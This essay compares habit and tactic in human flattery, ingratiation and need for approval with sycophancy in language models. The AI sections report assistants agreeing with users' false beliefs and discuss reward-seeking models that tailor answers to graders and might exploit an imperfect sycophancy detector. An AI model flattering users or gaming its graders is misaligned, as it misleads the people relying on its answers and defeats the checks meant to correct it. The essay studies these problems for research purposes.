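# Habit and Tactic in Human Approval-Seeking, and What They Show About Language Models

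## Habit, tactic and approval: the terms of the comparison

Approval-seeking is behaviour that tends to win another's liking, praise or agreement, whatever causes the behaviour. Psychologists have long studied it in people, as flattery, conformity and the management of appearances. In the 2020s, AI researchers began to study similar behaviour in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often agree with users who are wrong.

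Suppose a manager presents a weak plan and an employee says it looks excellent. The compliment would sound the same to an onlooker whether it came from habit, tactic or both. After fifteen years of praising managers' plans, the employee may do it automatically when a manager shows slides and looks expectant. Or the employee may have worked out that this manager enjoys praise and decides on promotions next month. Both can be true at once, since someone can decide to stay on the manager's good side and then word the praise out of habit.

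Approval-seeking is tactical when the actor chooses it because they expect it to work on a particular audience, and when it changes as that expectation changes. It is habitual when familiar cues trigger it because of past repetition or reward, and when it is slow to change once it is no longer rewarded. Whether this distinction holds in a mind that learns from reward is an old question about people, and it has become a practical one for language models because companies train them partly on human approval.

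### The devaluation test

The standard way to tell a habit from a tactic in research on animal learning is to make a reward less valuable and see whether the behaviour that earned it declines. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early case reported by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats were given the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the comparison group did.

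The lever delivered nothing during that last stage, and the test depends on this. If pellets had come, a rat could have tasted one, found it disgusting and learned on the spot to press less. Without them, a rat could hold back only by remembering that the lever brought pellets and that pellets were now bad. Psychologists call an action that passes this test goal-directed.

Other rats fail this test, which shows habit in the strict sense. *Stimulus control of habits* reported a 2023 experiment in which rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Lithium chloride then put them off the pellets, but in the test without pellets they still chose the right lever for each signal and pressed as much as control rats, which had received a harmless salt injection. They pressed less than the control rats only when pressing produced pellets again.

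For the employee, a promotion that no longer matters is like the spoiled pellet. Someone who has just accepted a job elsewhere has little use for the manager's good opinion. If they praise the next weak plan as warmly as the last, they resemble the rats that kept pressing. Researchers can also leave the reward unchanged but break its link to the action, which they call contingency degradation. In the employee's case, the promotion still matters, but a committee that has never met them now decides it.

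A failed test is weaker evidence of habit than it looks. Balleine and his co-authors trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a set order, to get sugar water. Making the rats ill once, straight afterwards, reduced whichever action came just before the sugar water but not the earlier one. When other rats tasted the sugar water again after the illness, they performed the earlier action less as well. The researchers interpreted this to mean that an animal sometimes has to experience the reward as bad before that knowledge affects everything it does to get the reward. It has also been hard to train habits in people. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one laboratory study had turned human behaviour into habit in this sense through long training, and that two larger attempts to repeat the result failed.

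### Three processes under one word

"Habit" covers more than one mechanism. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of driving home from work. A driver who has promised to buy toilet paper can use a mental map to work out a route past the shop. This is planning, or model-based control, which means choosing an action by predicting what it will lead to and how much that outcome is now worth. The driver can also take the usual road because it has served well. If a stored score of how rewarding each action has been guides that choice, with no prediction of consequences, the process is cached-value control, which the technical literature calls model-free. A repetition habit is a still simpler tendency to repeat what one has often done, with no estimate of its value.

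The difference between a cached value and a repetition habit comes down to one symbol. A simple rule for updating a cached value is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $V$ is the stored score, $r$ the reward just received and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If praise meets with a cold stare, $r$ is 0 and the score falls. Now fix $r$ at 1 whatever happens. The score climbs every time the act occurs, and what it tracks is repetition.

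Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found that this outcome-blind version fits people's behaviour surprisingly well. The study reanalysed seven datasets, with 594 participants who learned by trial and error which action went with which stimulus. People avoided their earlier mistakes when they had only a few stimuli to learn, but with six, most groups showed no sign of doing so. The best model combined a fast working memory, which registers failure, with a slow process that strengthens whatever the person did. Neither part is a reward learner in the usual sense, but together they look like one because memory guides early choices towards rewarded actions, which repetition then strengthens.

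Nebe and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. They varied how often people made a choice separately from how much it was rewarded, and in one task they gave no external reward at all. Frequent choices still became more habitual. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025), 70 people steered a character around a grid for points. A mixture of reward-seeking and simple repetition explained their moves best, with large differences between individuals.

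There is still evidence for cached values, though. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) describes people who, even after explicit instruction, attached value to features of their actions that did not affect reward, and lost money as a result. Learning from reward can evidently conflict with what a person knows.

Kool and colleagues describe a game in which planning and cached values lead to different choices. A player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet the rest of the time. If a ship lands on the less likely planet and the player finds treasure there, a cached-value learner picks the same ship again because that choice was rewarded, while a planner switches to the other ship because it reaches that planet more often. People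 do some of both, but their planning almost disappears when a second task occupies their working memory.

Kool and colleagues identify habit with cached-value control. Nebe and colleagues reject this because an established habit no longer depends on reward, while a cached value always does. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, describe both traditions and a further dispute over whether goals also drive habits. Nebe and colleagues also gave the same people six laboratory tests of habit and found no evidence that the tests measured a common thing.

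For approval-seeking, the dispute means that sensitivity to reward does not prove a tactic. Hackel, Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition*, adapted the two-stage game to social choices. People went back to partners who had rewarded them in the past, even after accounting for what they currently knew about those partners' worth. An employee could likewise flatter only the managers who used to reward flattery, without having a plan. The employee's behavior after receiving news, but before any new experience, is more telling. In pure form, the three processes predict the following.

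| Process | What the employee carries from the past | On hearing that a distant committee now decides promotions | After months of praise that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition habit | A tendency that grows with each compliment | Praises the manager as before | Still praises, if anything more readily |
| Cached-value control | A score for how well praise has paid | Praises the manager as before | Praises less and less |
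| Planning | Knowledge of who decides and what pleases them | Stops, or turns to the committee | Stopped long ago |

Habitual approval-seeking, as defined above, takes in both of the top rows. Only the bottom row is tactical.

### Automatic in four ways

Approval-seeking can be partly deliberate and partly automatic, so calling habits unconscious and tactics deliberate does not reliably separate the two. Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, identified four features of automatic processes: the person is unaware of the process, did not intend it, spends little effort on it and finds it hard to stop. Complex social behaviour usually has only some of these features. An employee can walk into the meeting intending to please the manager and find that the compliment takes no effort. Another can notice they are gushing, want to stop, and carry on.

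Lack of awareness and lack of control tend to go together because, as Melnikoff and colleagues note, people struggle to control something they do not know they are doing. They also describe Balleine and Dezfouli's proposal that an act can be chosen for a goal but carried out automatically. A regular tea drinker decides to make tea, and then each step, from the teabag to the water to the pouring, triggers the next. Flattery could easily work this way, so a quick, effortless compliment may still serve a plan, and someone may flatter from habit even while aware of doing it. Effort is the most useful clue of the four, since a distracting task suppresses planning in the spaceship game, but a well-practised tactic might need very little effort.

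### Approval as a training signal

A language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers then usually train it further on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the model so that people rate its answers higher. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. In the most common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving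 too far from where it started. The result is a policy, which is the rule stored in the network's weights that turns an input into an output.

Sycophancy is a language model's excessive agreement with, or praise of, its user. It drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users to the point of unreliability, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Sharma and colleagues had already found sycophancy in five leading assistants. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises another of their findings, that human raters tend to favour answers that match the user's views.

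Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference passes from raters to the policy in the narrow case of agreement with a user's false belief. They found that light optimisation makes agreement more common if the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average. To test how often this happens, they took prompts in which a user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring reply from larger batches made sycophancy more frequent. On the rest it made sycophancy rarer, so optimising for raters' approval also made the model more truthful.

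RLHF is unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). Checkpoints from before post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, while every checkpoint from after it did. But the researchers also identified another sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, and earlier researchers had found sycophancy in models with no post-training.

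### Why the difference matters for models

Knowing that reward shaped a policy isn't enough to tell what kind of policy it is. Reward trained both the rats that stopped pressing and the rats that carried on. A sycophantic model might have something like a reflex that tilts its answer towards any opinion the user states. Or it might represent who is judging the answer and what that judge likes, and fit the answer to the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls this second disposition reward-seeking and notes that it can be hard to detect. While the grader and the developer want the same thing, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that simply follows the developer's intentions. Their answers differ only when the reward-seeking model has reason to think that the grader and the developer disagree.

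A reflex should appear only where its cues do, so a model that flatters by reflex may compliment a poem even when the user asks for savage criticism. A model that flatters as a tactic could adapt to whoever is judging and criticize the poem savagely, whether or not it deserved it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes the general argument. A model that pursues reward as such and a model with a "kludge" of separate tendencies, including flattery, can behave identically in training. In new situations, the reward-pursuing model has a motive to find new ways to get reward, while the kludge is unlikely to produce competent strategies that training never required. The post acknowledges that this picture leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives. Even a narrow reflex could appear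 often, since a cue as ordinary as a user with an opinion is present in many conversations.

The right repair may also differ between habit and tactic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. This looks promising against a habit, because it removes the reward that built it. But the method needs an automatic detector of agreement, and they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors, especially since an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying "yes". A model that already fits its answers to its judges could fit them to the detector as well.

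## Ingratiation toward people with power

Ingratiation is behaviour that makes a particular person like the actor more, often to gain a benefit that person controls. An employee who praises a manager's weak plan is a standard case. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones made ingratiation a research topic with a 1964 book. Later research contains some of the best evidence that people seek approval tactically, as well as reasons to doubt that they are always calculating when they do.

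### Jones's account

Jones defined ingratiation as behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target", as quoted in Tulips's doctoral thesis, *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (1977), which reviews the early experiments. He thought this definition was too broad, because people try to be liked all the time. In his view, ingratiation differs because it goes beyond what everyday politeness requires and exploits the other person's trust that everyone is playing fair. For example, a student who hands in an essay and lies to the tutor about how many other deadlines got in the way is claiming credit for effort that the tutor cannot check.

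The word "designed" makes motive part of the definition. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car later and plain helpfulness if you do not. On that reading, all ingratiation is tactical, and an employee who praises managers out of habit is not ingratiating, even if the managers like them more for it. Whether behavior is tactical ought to be settled with evidence, so it is safer to treat the design as a hypothesis about each case.

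Jones sorted the tactics into three groups: praising the other person, agreeing with their opinions, and presenting oneself as attractive or deserving. Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton count doing favours as a fourth. When presenting themselves, job candidates may talk up their achievements or admit to weaknesses in the hope of seeming candid. Tulips points out that modesty can also work as indirect flattery, since someone who disclaims a quality may imply that the listener has it.

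According to Jones, whether someone ingratiates depends on three factors. The first is the value of the benefit, which is higher if nobody else can supply it. The second is the person's own estimate of the chance of success. Tulips gives the example of a suitor who has to guess both whether a compliment will please a woman and whether it will lead to a date, since she may enjoy it and still think of him as a charming old gentleman. The third is perceived legitimacy, or how justified the person feels in ingratiating.

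The first two combine as they would in any bet. If $p$ is the estimated chance of success, $y$ the value of the benefit and $z$ the cost of an attempt that fails, the expected gain is

$$p\,y - (1-p)\,z.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee values a promotion at 100 points and can get it only with the manager's favour. If the manager sees through a compliment, the employee loses respect worth 20 points. If the employee thinks a compliment has a 30% chance of working, the expected gain is 30 − 14 = 16 points, so it is worth trying. At a 10% chance, the expected gain is 10 − 18 = −8 points, so keeping quiet is better. The break-even chance is one in six.

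Tulips argues that legitimacy is redundant in this scheme, because moral discomfort can be subtracted from the benefit like any other drawback. A captured explorer who flatters a chief to escape death is unlikely to agonise later about having been insincere, so there is almost nothing to subtract. The calculation works, but Jones also held that people can often convince themselves that they are not ingratiating at all. Moral discomfort fits oddly into the calculation if people can remove it by misdescribing their own behaviour.

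### Experiments on tailoring and influence

Most of the early experiments asked some people to ingratiate themselves and others to be honest. In 1962 Jones, Gergen and Davis had a male graduate student interview women who did not know him. The women told to impress him described themselves more favourably than the women told to be accurate. People seem to boast when they know nothing about the person they want to please.

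In *Tactics of ingratiation among leaders and subordinates in a status hierarchy* (1963), Jones, Gergen and Jones used the method in a naval training programme, where rank was real. Each cadet described himself to a partner of higher or lower rank. Some were told to win the partner over, and others served as controls. As Tulips recounts, junior cadets trying to please a superior described themselves less favourably than the controls did, but only on qualities they considered important, which were probably the ones that mattered for rank. Senior cadets trying to get along with a junior also became more modest, especially on qualities they considered unimportant.

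The researchers interpreted the juniors' modesty as a way of making the superior look better by comparison. The sociologist Peter Blau similarly interpreted the seniors' behaviour as a way of seeming approachable without giving up authority. Both ranks were humble, but about different things, and each choice suited their position. A general habit of modesty would not produce that pattern.

In a related experiment, reported in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, Gergen and Taylor (1969) varied each pair's goal. Low-status participants who had heard nothing about their partner's expectations presented themselves more positively when the goal was productivity and disparaged themselves when it was solidarity. High-status participants, who had less to gain from being liked, did not change how they presented themselves.

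An experiment that instructs people to ingratiate shows that they know how, but not that they would do it unasked. Some evidence suggests they would. Gergen and Wishnov gave no such instruction in 1965, and their participants still became more boastful with a boastful partner and more modest with a humble one. When Schneider and Eustis repeated the comparison in 1972 with explicit instructions, the ingratiators showed the same matching but did not differ significantly from the controls. Tulips concludes that most encounters already contain a good deal of attraction-seeking. A null result is weak support for that, and people might also match a partner's tone without wanting anything from them.

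In 1975, Zanna and Pack came closer to testing motive, without telling anyone to ingratiate themselves. Women learned that they would meet a man who was attractive or unattractive and whose views of women were traditional or liberal. They described themselves as more traditional to the traditional man and more liberal to the liberal one, but only if he was attractive. Their behaviour changed with the value of the benefit, much as a rat stops pressing a lever for a pellet it no longer wants.

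In 1965, Jones, Gergen, Gumpert and Thibaut varied whether ingratiation could influence an evaluation. Men worked under a supervisor who would evaluate their performance. Some had a supervisor with discretion over what counted as a good answer, so his opinion of a worker could affect the evaluation. Others had a supervisor who had to apply standards fixed in advance. The men did more to ingratiate themselves when the supervisor had discretion.

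This is a direct test of tactics because it leaves the supervisor and the reward in place and removes only the chance that pleasing him will help. In the illustration above, $p$ drops to zero and the compliment loses 20 points however much the promotion is worth. The test is close to the contingency degradation described in the previous section, but it improves on most animal versions because the men learned whether the supervisor had discretion before any attempt to flatter him had succeeded or failed. A cached score for "praise the boss" would have applied equally to both supervisors.

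A defender of habit could reply that someone who has worked for both kinds of boss may have learned to be warm toward those with discretion and not to bother with those who follow a rulebook. Like the rats that pressed the right lever out of habit, such a person could fit their behaviour to the situation without predicting any consequences.

In a 1969 experiment by Stires and Jones, each participant depended on an interviewer who would choose people for either a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid clerical one. The interviewer's stated preference would decide the matter in both conditions, but in one, participants believed he thought a coin toss would decide it. In the other, they believed he knew the decision was his. Participants described themselves more modestly when they believed he knew.

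Of the early experiments, this one looks most like planning. The interviewer had the same power in both conditions but more reason to be suspicious in one, and participants apparently worked that out and toned down their claims. It is hard to see what past reward could have trained this difference, since few people have ever had their pay set by someone who thinks a coin is setting it.

Tulips explains another result in the same way. In an experiment by Gergen and Wishnov, people who expected to meet their partner again were more modest than those who expected no further contact. The experimenters had predicted that people expecting another meeting would avoid admitting weakness, to keep their standing. Tulips argues that a boast is riskier when the listener will have time to check it. This is plausible, but people could also have learned the same caution from being caught out over a lifetime,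 without forecasting the risk.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

The more someone depends on another person, the more they can gain from being liked by that person, but the more suspicious their flattery looks. Researchers call this the ingratiator's dilemma. Vonk notes that onlookers easily spot a subordinate who flatters a superior, because the subordinate's dependence suggests an ulterior motive.

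This can work against the person who needs the benefit most. In the invented example, if the promotion's value doubles to 200 points, but the manager knows how badly the employee wants it and discounts the praise so heavily that its chance of working falls to 5%, the expected gain drops from 16 points to 10 − 19 = −9. The employee would then do better not to flatter.

Gordon (1996) pooled the results of 69 studies in a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online guide to research on career success, breaks the results down by tactic. Its figures are differences, in standard deviations, between people exposed to the tactic and people who were not.

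| Tactic | Effect |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation, all kinds | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or the ingratiator's own choice | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |
| *Kinds of self-presentation:* | |
| Modesty | 0.77 |
| Apologising for poor performance | 0.59 |
| General instruction to make a good impression | 0.28 |
| Friendly body language, using the person's name | −0.14 |
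| Self-promotion | −0.17 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of people who receive flattery respond more favourably than the average person who does not. Flattery was the most effective tactic whatever the target's status, but its lead was largest when the target was a superior. Between equals, agreement worked almost as well, and the other tactics were not far behind.

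These numbers are some evidence against the idea that ingratiators calculate well. Self-promotion tends to backfire and modesty does very well, yet the women in the 1962 interviews boasted when they wanted to impress. People free to choose their own tactics also did worse, on average, than people who only flattered, although that row of the table also includes people told to combine several tactics. Still, participants told only to make a good impression achieved a respectable 0.28. People seem to have a serviceable but far from optimal sense of what pleases others, which could come from either rough planning or years of uneven feedback.

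Given the dilemma, it is also surprising that flattery works so well on superiors. Gordon found that targets and bystanders judged ingratiators differently, and Vonk reports that targets are less suspicious than onlookers, since they like to think well of themselves and the flatterer gives them a reason to. This may be part of the explanation. Even people who see through a compliment usually enjoy it a little. However, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2024) argues that leaders risk looking naive when others see them reward flatterers.

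The evidence for ingratiation is weaker in real workplaces. *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that the average effect in Gordon's field studies was negative. Its author adds in a later comment that the gap between laboratory and field disappears once the analysis accounts for how transparent the ingratiation was. That fits the dilemma, since close colleagues can detect a change in someone's manner more easily than strangers can. However, the same guide cites a 2003 review by Higgins, Judge and Ferris of 23 studies, in which ingratiation correlated at 0.23 with success at work. Of the six influence tactics they compared, only rational argument did better.

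If flattery fails in many offices, the people who keep using it seem to be acting out of habit. Field correlations cannot establish this, because an employee whose work is going badly has more reason to flatter the boss and would probably get a poor evaluation anyway. To show habit, researchers would have to follow the same people after their flattery stopped working and see who continued.

### Ingratiators who do not see their motive

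Some ingratiation is calculated and serves a long-term plan. Vonk describes enslaved people in America who acted subservient and agreed with white authority figures to get lighter work, hoping that their captors would eventually watch them less closely and they could escape.

Vonk thinks that ingratiation is often unconscious and that people probably do it far more than they realise. This complicates the claim that human sycophancy is deliberate while a chatbot's is not. The flatterer may leave the conversation feeling only that the two of them get along very well. The target wants to believe the praise, and the flatterer wants the benefit without feeling like a flatterer, so neither has much reason to look closely at what happened. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older psychological sense, to describe thinking that follows wishes.

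People can ingratiate themselves without noticing, though, even when it isn't a habit. An employee may sincerely believe they enjoy the manager's company and still lose interest on hearing that someone else now decides promotions. If they stayed just as warm for months afterward, habit or friendship would be a better explanation than tactics. Jones's remark concerns what people notice about their motives, so it isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

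Jones, Gergen and Davis made the one early attempt to identify the schemers among people who ingratiate themselves. They gave the women in their 1962 study a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Scores made no difference to how the women presented themselves. This might suggest that ingratiation does not require a scheming temperament, but the researchers themselves had doubts about the questionnaire, so the study can't settle the question.

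Westphal and Shani (2016), in *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, asked how some company directors successfully ingratiate themselves with high-status colleagues, who are the most attractive targets but tend to be the hardest to win over. They proposed that directors prepare by thinking about what they have in common with the colleague and avoiding thoughts of how they differ. This produces real liking and admiration, which make the directors' compliments less likely to look insincere.

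*How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target* (Fradera, 2016) describes a study of 278 directors of large US companies. In the six months before board nominations, each had at least one meeting coming up with a director who had a say in appointments to another company's board. Before the meetings, the researchers surveyed participants on how much they had been thinking about similarities and differences. They also asked about compliments, expressions of admiration, smiling and laughter during the meetings.

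The more a director had dwelt on common ground, the more their ingratiation helped them get recommended for a board seat. Directors who did this most were nearly three times as likely to get a recommendation as those who did it to an average degree. They did it more when the other person was unlike them, which is also when it helped most. A University of Michigan press release, *How to succeed in business without sucking up* (2015), adds that directors' liking and admiration for the high-status colleague rose sharply just before the meeting, and that the colleagues rated these directors as highly likeable.

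The timing is the most suggestive part, because directors who were simply fond of these colleagues would have little reason to feel fondest just before an important meeting. In the press release, Westphal calls the successful directors "strategic". Fradera is more careful and says nobody knows whether they talked themselves into liking the colleague deliberately or more automatically, as people do with much of their everyday self-presentation. After years of such meetings, the directors may well have come to look for common ground out of habit whenever they were due to meet someone important.

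Westphal and Shani also did not assign anyone to think about similarities, so they cannot rule out that directors who readily find common ground happen to be better company. Researchers could settle this with an experiment in which they ask half of a group to think about similarities beforehand, but that would not show how the other half prepare without instructions.

Even if Westphal is right that the preparation is a tactic, the compliments in the meeting are not, because a director who has come to admire a colleague does not need to plan each one. The director resembles the tea drinker in the previous section, except that the director's plan works through a feeling.

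This creates a difficulty for the devaluation test. If the colleague arrived and announced that they had just given up their say over board appointments, a director who had only been acting would have no more use for compliments. A director who had worked up real admiration might well still compliment the colleague, at least that afternoon. By the usual standard, this second director would seem to be acting out of habit, even though the admiration was an hour old and nothing had yet rewarded it.

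## Need for approval and socially desirable answers

The company directors worked up a liking for a colleague before a meeting that could win them a board seat, but some people seem to want everyone to think well of them, even strangers who have nothing to give them. Psychologists call this the need for approval, a lasting disposition to want others' good opinion or to fear their bad opinion.

In the formula for an ingratiator's expected gain, $p\,y - (1-p)\,z$, a high need for approval would mean a large $y$ with every audience. Someone with this need could flatter everyone and still be acting tactically, because they expect to gain each time. Or they may have praised people so often that they now do it without weighing the possible gain and loss. Similar behaviour toward everyone therefore doesn't prove habit.

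### Approved but rare

People who fill in a personality questionnaire may describe themselves more favourably than is accurate, which is called socially desirable responding. In the 1950s many psychologists treated it as an error to correct for. Allen Edwards had built a common measure of it from items in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire for detecting mental disorder. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that a high score on Edwards's scale might simply reflect a lack of symptoms. A student who denies sleeping badly might be trying to look good, or might sleep well. Most students have few symptoms, and those in Crowne and Marlowe's sample averaged almost 32 out of 39 on the scale.

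Crowne and Marlowe chose items about conduct that society approves of but people seldom manage, so that a good score would be hard to earn honestly. One item states that the respondent has never intensely disliked anyone, and the desirable answer is to agree. Another states that the respondent sometimes enjoys gossip, and the desirable answer is to deny it. Neither answer suggests mental illness.

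They gave 50 candidate items to ten judges from a university psychology department, who marked the answer to each that college students would consider desirable. At least nine of the ten agreed on 47 items. They then tested these on 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high totals from low ones. "True" is the desirable answer to 18 of them and "false" to the other 15, so someone who answers "true" to everything scores 18. The average among 120 students was about 14, and most scored within six points of it. Students who took the test again a month later got very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.89. The new scale was also much less closely related to illness. Edwards's scale correlated at −0.80 with the MMPI's measure of obsessive anxiety, and the new one at −0.30.

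Crowne and Marlowe proposed that people describe themselves favourably, even claiming 25 improbable virtues, to win others' approval, as Crowne (1983) recounts in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short essay on the scale's history. This explanation infers a motive from questionnaire answers, and Crowne accepted that it needed support from outside the test. If high scorers want approval, they should also seek it when they are not answering a questionnaire.

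The scale had its own weakness. Judges rated how desirable each answer was, but Crowne and Marlowe reported no measurement of how rare the conduct was. A few people do check the car before every long drive, for example. Either the average student gave about 14 dishonest answers, or some of these virtues are more common than Crowne and Marlowe assumed.

### High scorers in the laboratory

In 1961 Marlowe and Crowne gave people a long, boring task and asked what they thought of it. Those who scored high on need for approval described it more favourably. *The Effects of Positive and Negative Verbal Reinforcement on the Verbal Behavior* (Schultz, 1965) reports the result as significant at the .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. The significance level doesn't show how large the difference was. *Need for Approval and the Effects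 of Normative and Competitive Incentives* (Brown, 1973) reports that high scorers also volunteered for another experiment of the same kind.

Volunteering takes time, so it is better evidence of a motive than praise is, but the experimenter was still the audience. A more telling test would have been for someone unconnected with the experiment to ask the same people about it on their way home. Those who had praised it to please the experimenter might then have complained, while those who speak well of most things would have praised it again.

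In 1962, Strickland and Crowne studied conformity in an experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's work on group pressure. Women could go along with other people's opinions or keep to their own. High scorers conformed more, this time at the .01 level. In his second *This Week's Citation Classic* essay, from 1991, Crowne recalls one woman who conformed almost completely. Interviewed afterwards, she cheerfully remarked, "That's teamwork, isn't it?" She knew she had conformed and described it in flattering terms. Someone who conforms as a tactic might talk that way, but so might someone who has always conformed out of habit and never had to defend it.

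The need for approval had less effect when researchers also varied the rewards for conforming. In *The effects of reinforcement and social approval on conforming behaviour*, Endler, Minden and North (1973) showed 144 students a fabricated group consensus, rewarding some for agreeing with it and others for disagreeing. Students conformed most when rewarded for agreeing and least when rewarded for disagreeing. Those with a high need for approval conformed only slightly more than the rest.

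### Guessing what the experimenter likes

Other experiments used rewards so small that participants might miss them. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked people in the 1950s to name as many words as they could in 50 minutes. With some participants, the examiner murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun, and they named more than twice as many plural nouns. A disapproving "huh-uh" reduced the number. Psychologists called this verbal conditioning, by analogy with training a rat to press a lever.

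In Crowne and Strickland's 1961 version of the experiment, the experimenter nodded as well as murmured. Brown reports that people with a high need for approval used more plural nouns than people with a low one, but not in a control group that got neither nods nor murmurs. Marlowe found the same pattern in 1962 when he rewarded people for saying good things about themselves.

In 1964 Marlowe and three colleagues had participants first watch someone who was working with the experimenter. In some sessions, the experimenter showed approval when this person said "I" or "we". High scorers who saw this later used those words more often themselves. Low scorers did not, and neither did high scorers who saw no approval given. The experimenter had never shown approval when the high scorers themselves said "I", so a stored score of their own past rewards can't easily explain the change. They seem to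 have learned what the experimenter liked by watching.

Psychologists disagreed about whether this sort of guesswork explained verbal conditioning as a whole. If approval makes people say more plural nouns when they have no idea why, it works on them much as food pellets work on a rat. If only people who have spotted the rule say more plurals, they are working out what another person wants. Dulany took the second view in 1961. According to Schultz, he found conditioning only in people who were aware of the rule and preferred to call it human problem-solving. Dulany also noticed that a wrong guess can still win approval. Someone who thinks the experimenter wants lists of similar things might say "rubies, emeralds, pearls", get a murmur of approval for each, and truthfully deny having thought about plurals.

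In a 1964 experiment, DeNike had participants write down their thoughts at regular intervals to see when they noticed the rule. Their use of the rewarded words rose at about the point where they first wrote down the rule, and those who never wrote it down did no better than a control group. *Verbal Conditioning Awareness and Intelligence* cites his later work with Spielberger as evidence that awareness plays a significant role. Verplanck had already offered a behaviourist answer in *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants* (1962), which treated a person's statement of the rule as one more verbal response that rewards could shape. On that view, noticing the rule need not cause the change.

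Someone who has noticed the rule still has to care about the reward. In 1963, Spielberger, Berger and Howard therefore studied awareness, need for approval and desire for the reinforcement together. *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research* (Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues, 1966) reports that need for approval turned out to be unrelated to conditioning.

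Rosenthal and colleagues got the same null result. They had 19 graduate students test 60 women from a Boston secretarial school. The women made up sentences from a set of verbs, beginning each with any of six pronouns. After the first 20 sentences, the experimenter said "good" whenever a woman began with "I" or "we". High scorers were no more likely than low scorers to increase their use of these words, but they were less likely to report afterwards that they had noticed the rule (a correlation of −0.30).

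The researchers suggested that high scorers may have realised that a psychologist would prefer them not to see through the experiment. If so, interviews about awareness are least reliable with the people who most want to please. Someone who seemed to respond to rewards automatically might have understood the experiment and tactfully hidden it.

The study's own numbers also cast doubt on the interviews. About three quarters of the women seemed clearly unaware of the rule. Yet in the groups where conditioning succeeded, the women averaged three more "I" or "we" sentences in the last 20 than in the first 20. If only the aware quarter had changed, and each group had its share of them, each aware woman would have had to add about 12. The most anyone could add was about 13, since two of the six pronouns earned approval and would come up by chance about seven times in 20. Some women may have changed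 without noticing, or many may have noticed and kept quiet. The words might also have become more common without approval, which the study can't rule out because it had no unrewarded group.

The researchers had told the experimenters that they resembled their participants, and had then described those participants in flattering or unflattering terms. Conditioning succeeded only for the experimenters who heard the flattering description, which was indirectly a compliment to them. The researchers tentatively suggest that the others said "good" with too little conviction. If so, approval may need to sound sincere to work as a reward.

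In 1970, Lee's *Verbal operant conditioning as a function of need for social approval* found no difference between students with high and low need for approval in a sample of 144. The experimenter said "good" or "fine" when students described hippies positively in one condition and negatively in another. Students gave more of the rewarded descriptions when these matched their existing opinion of hippies, but approval had no consistent effect when they didn't. Approval may change people's use of plural nouns so easily because saying them doesn't require going against an opinion.

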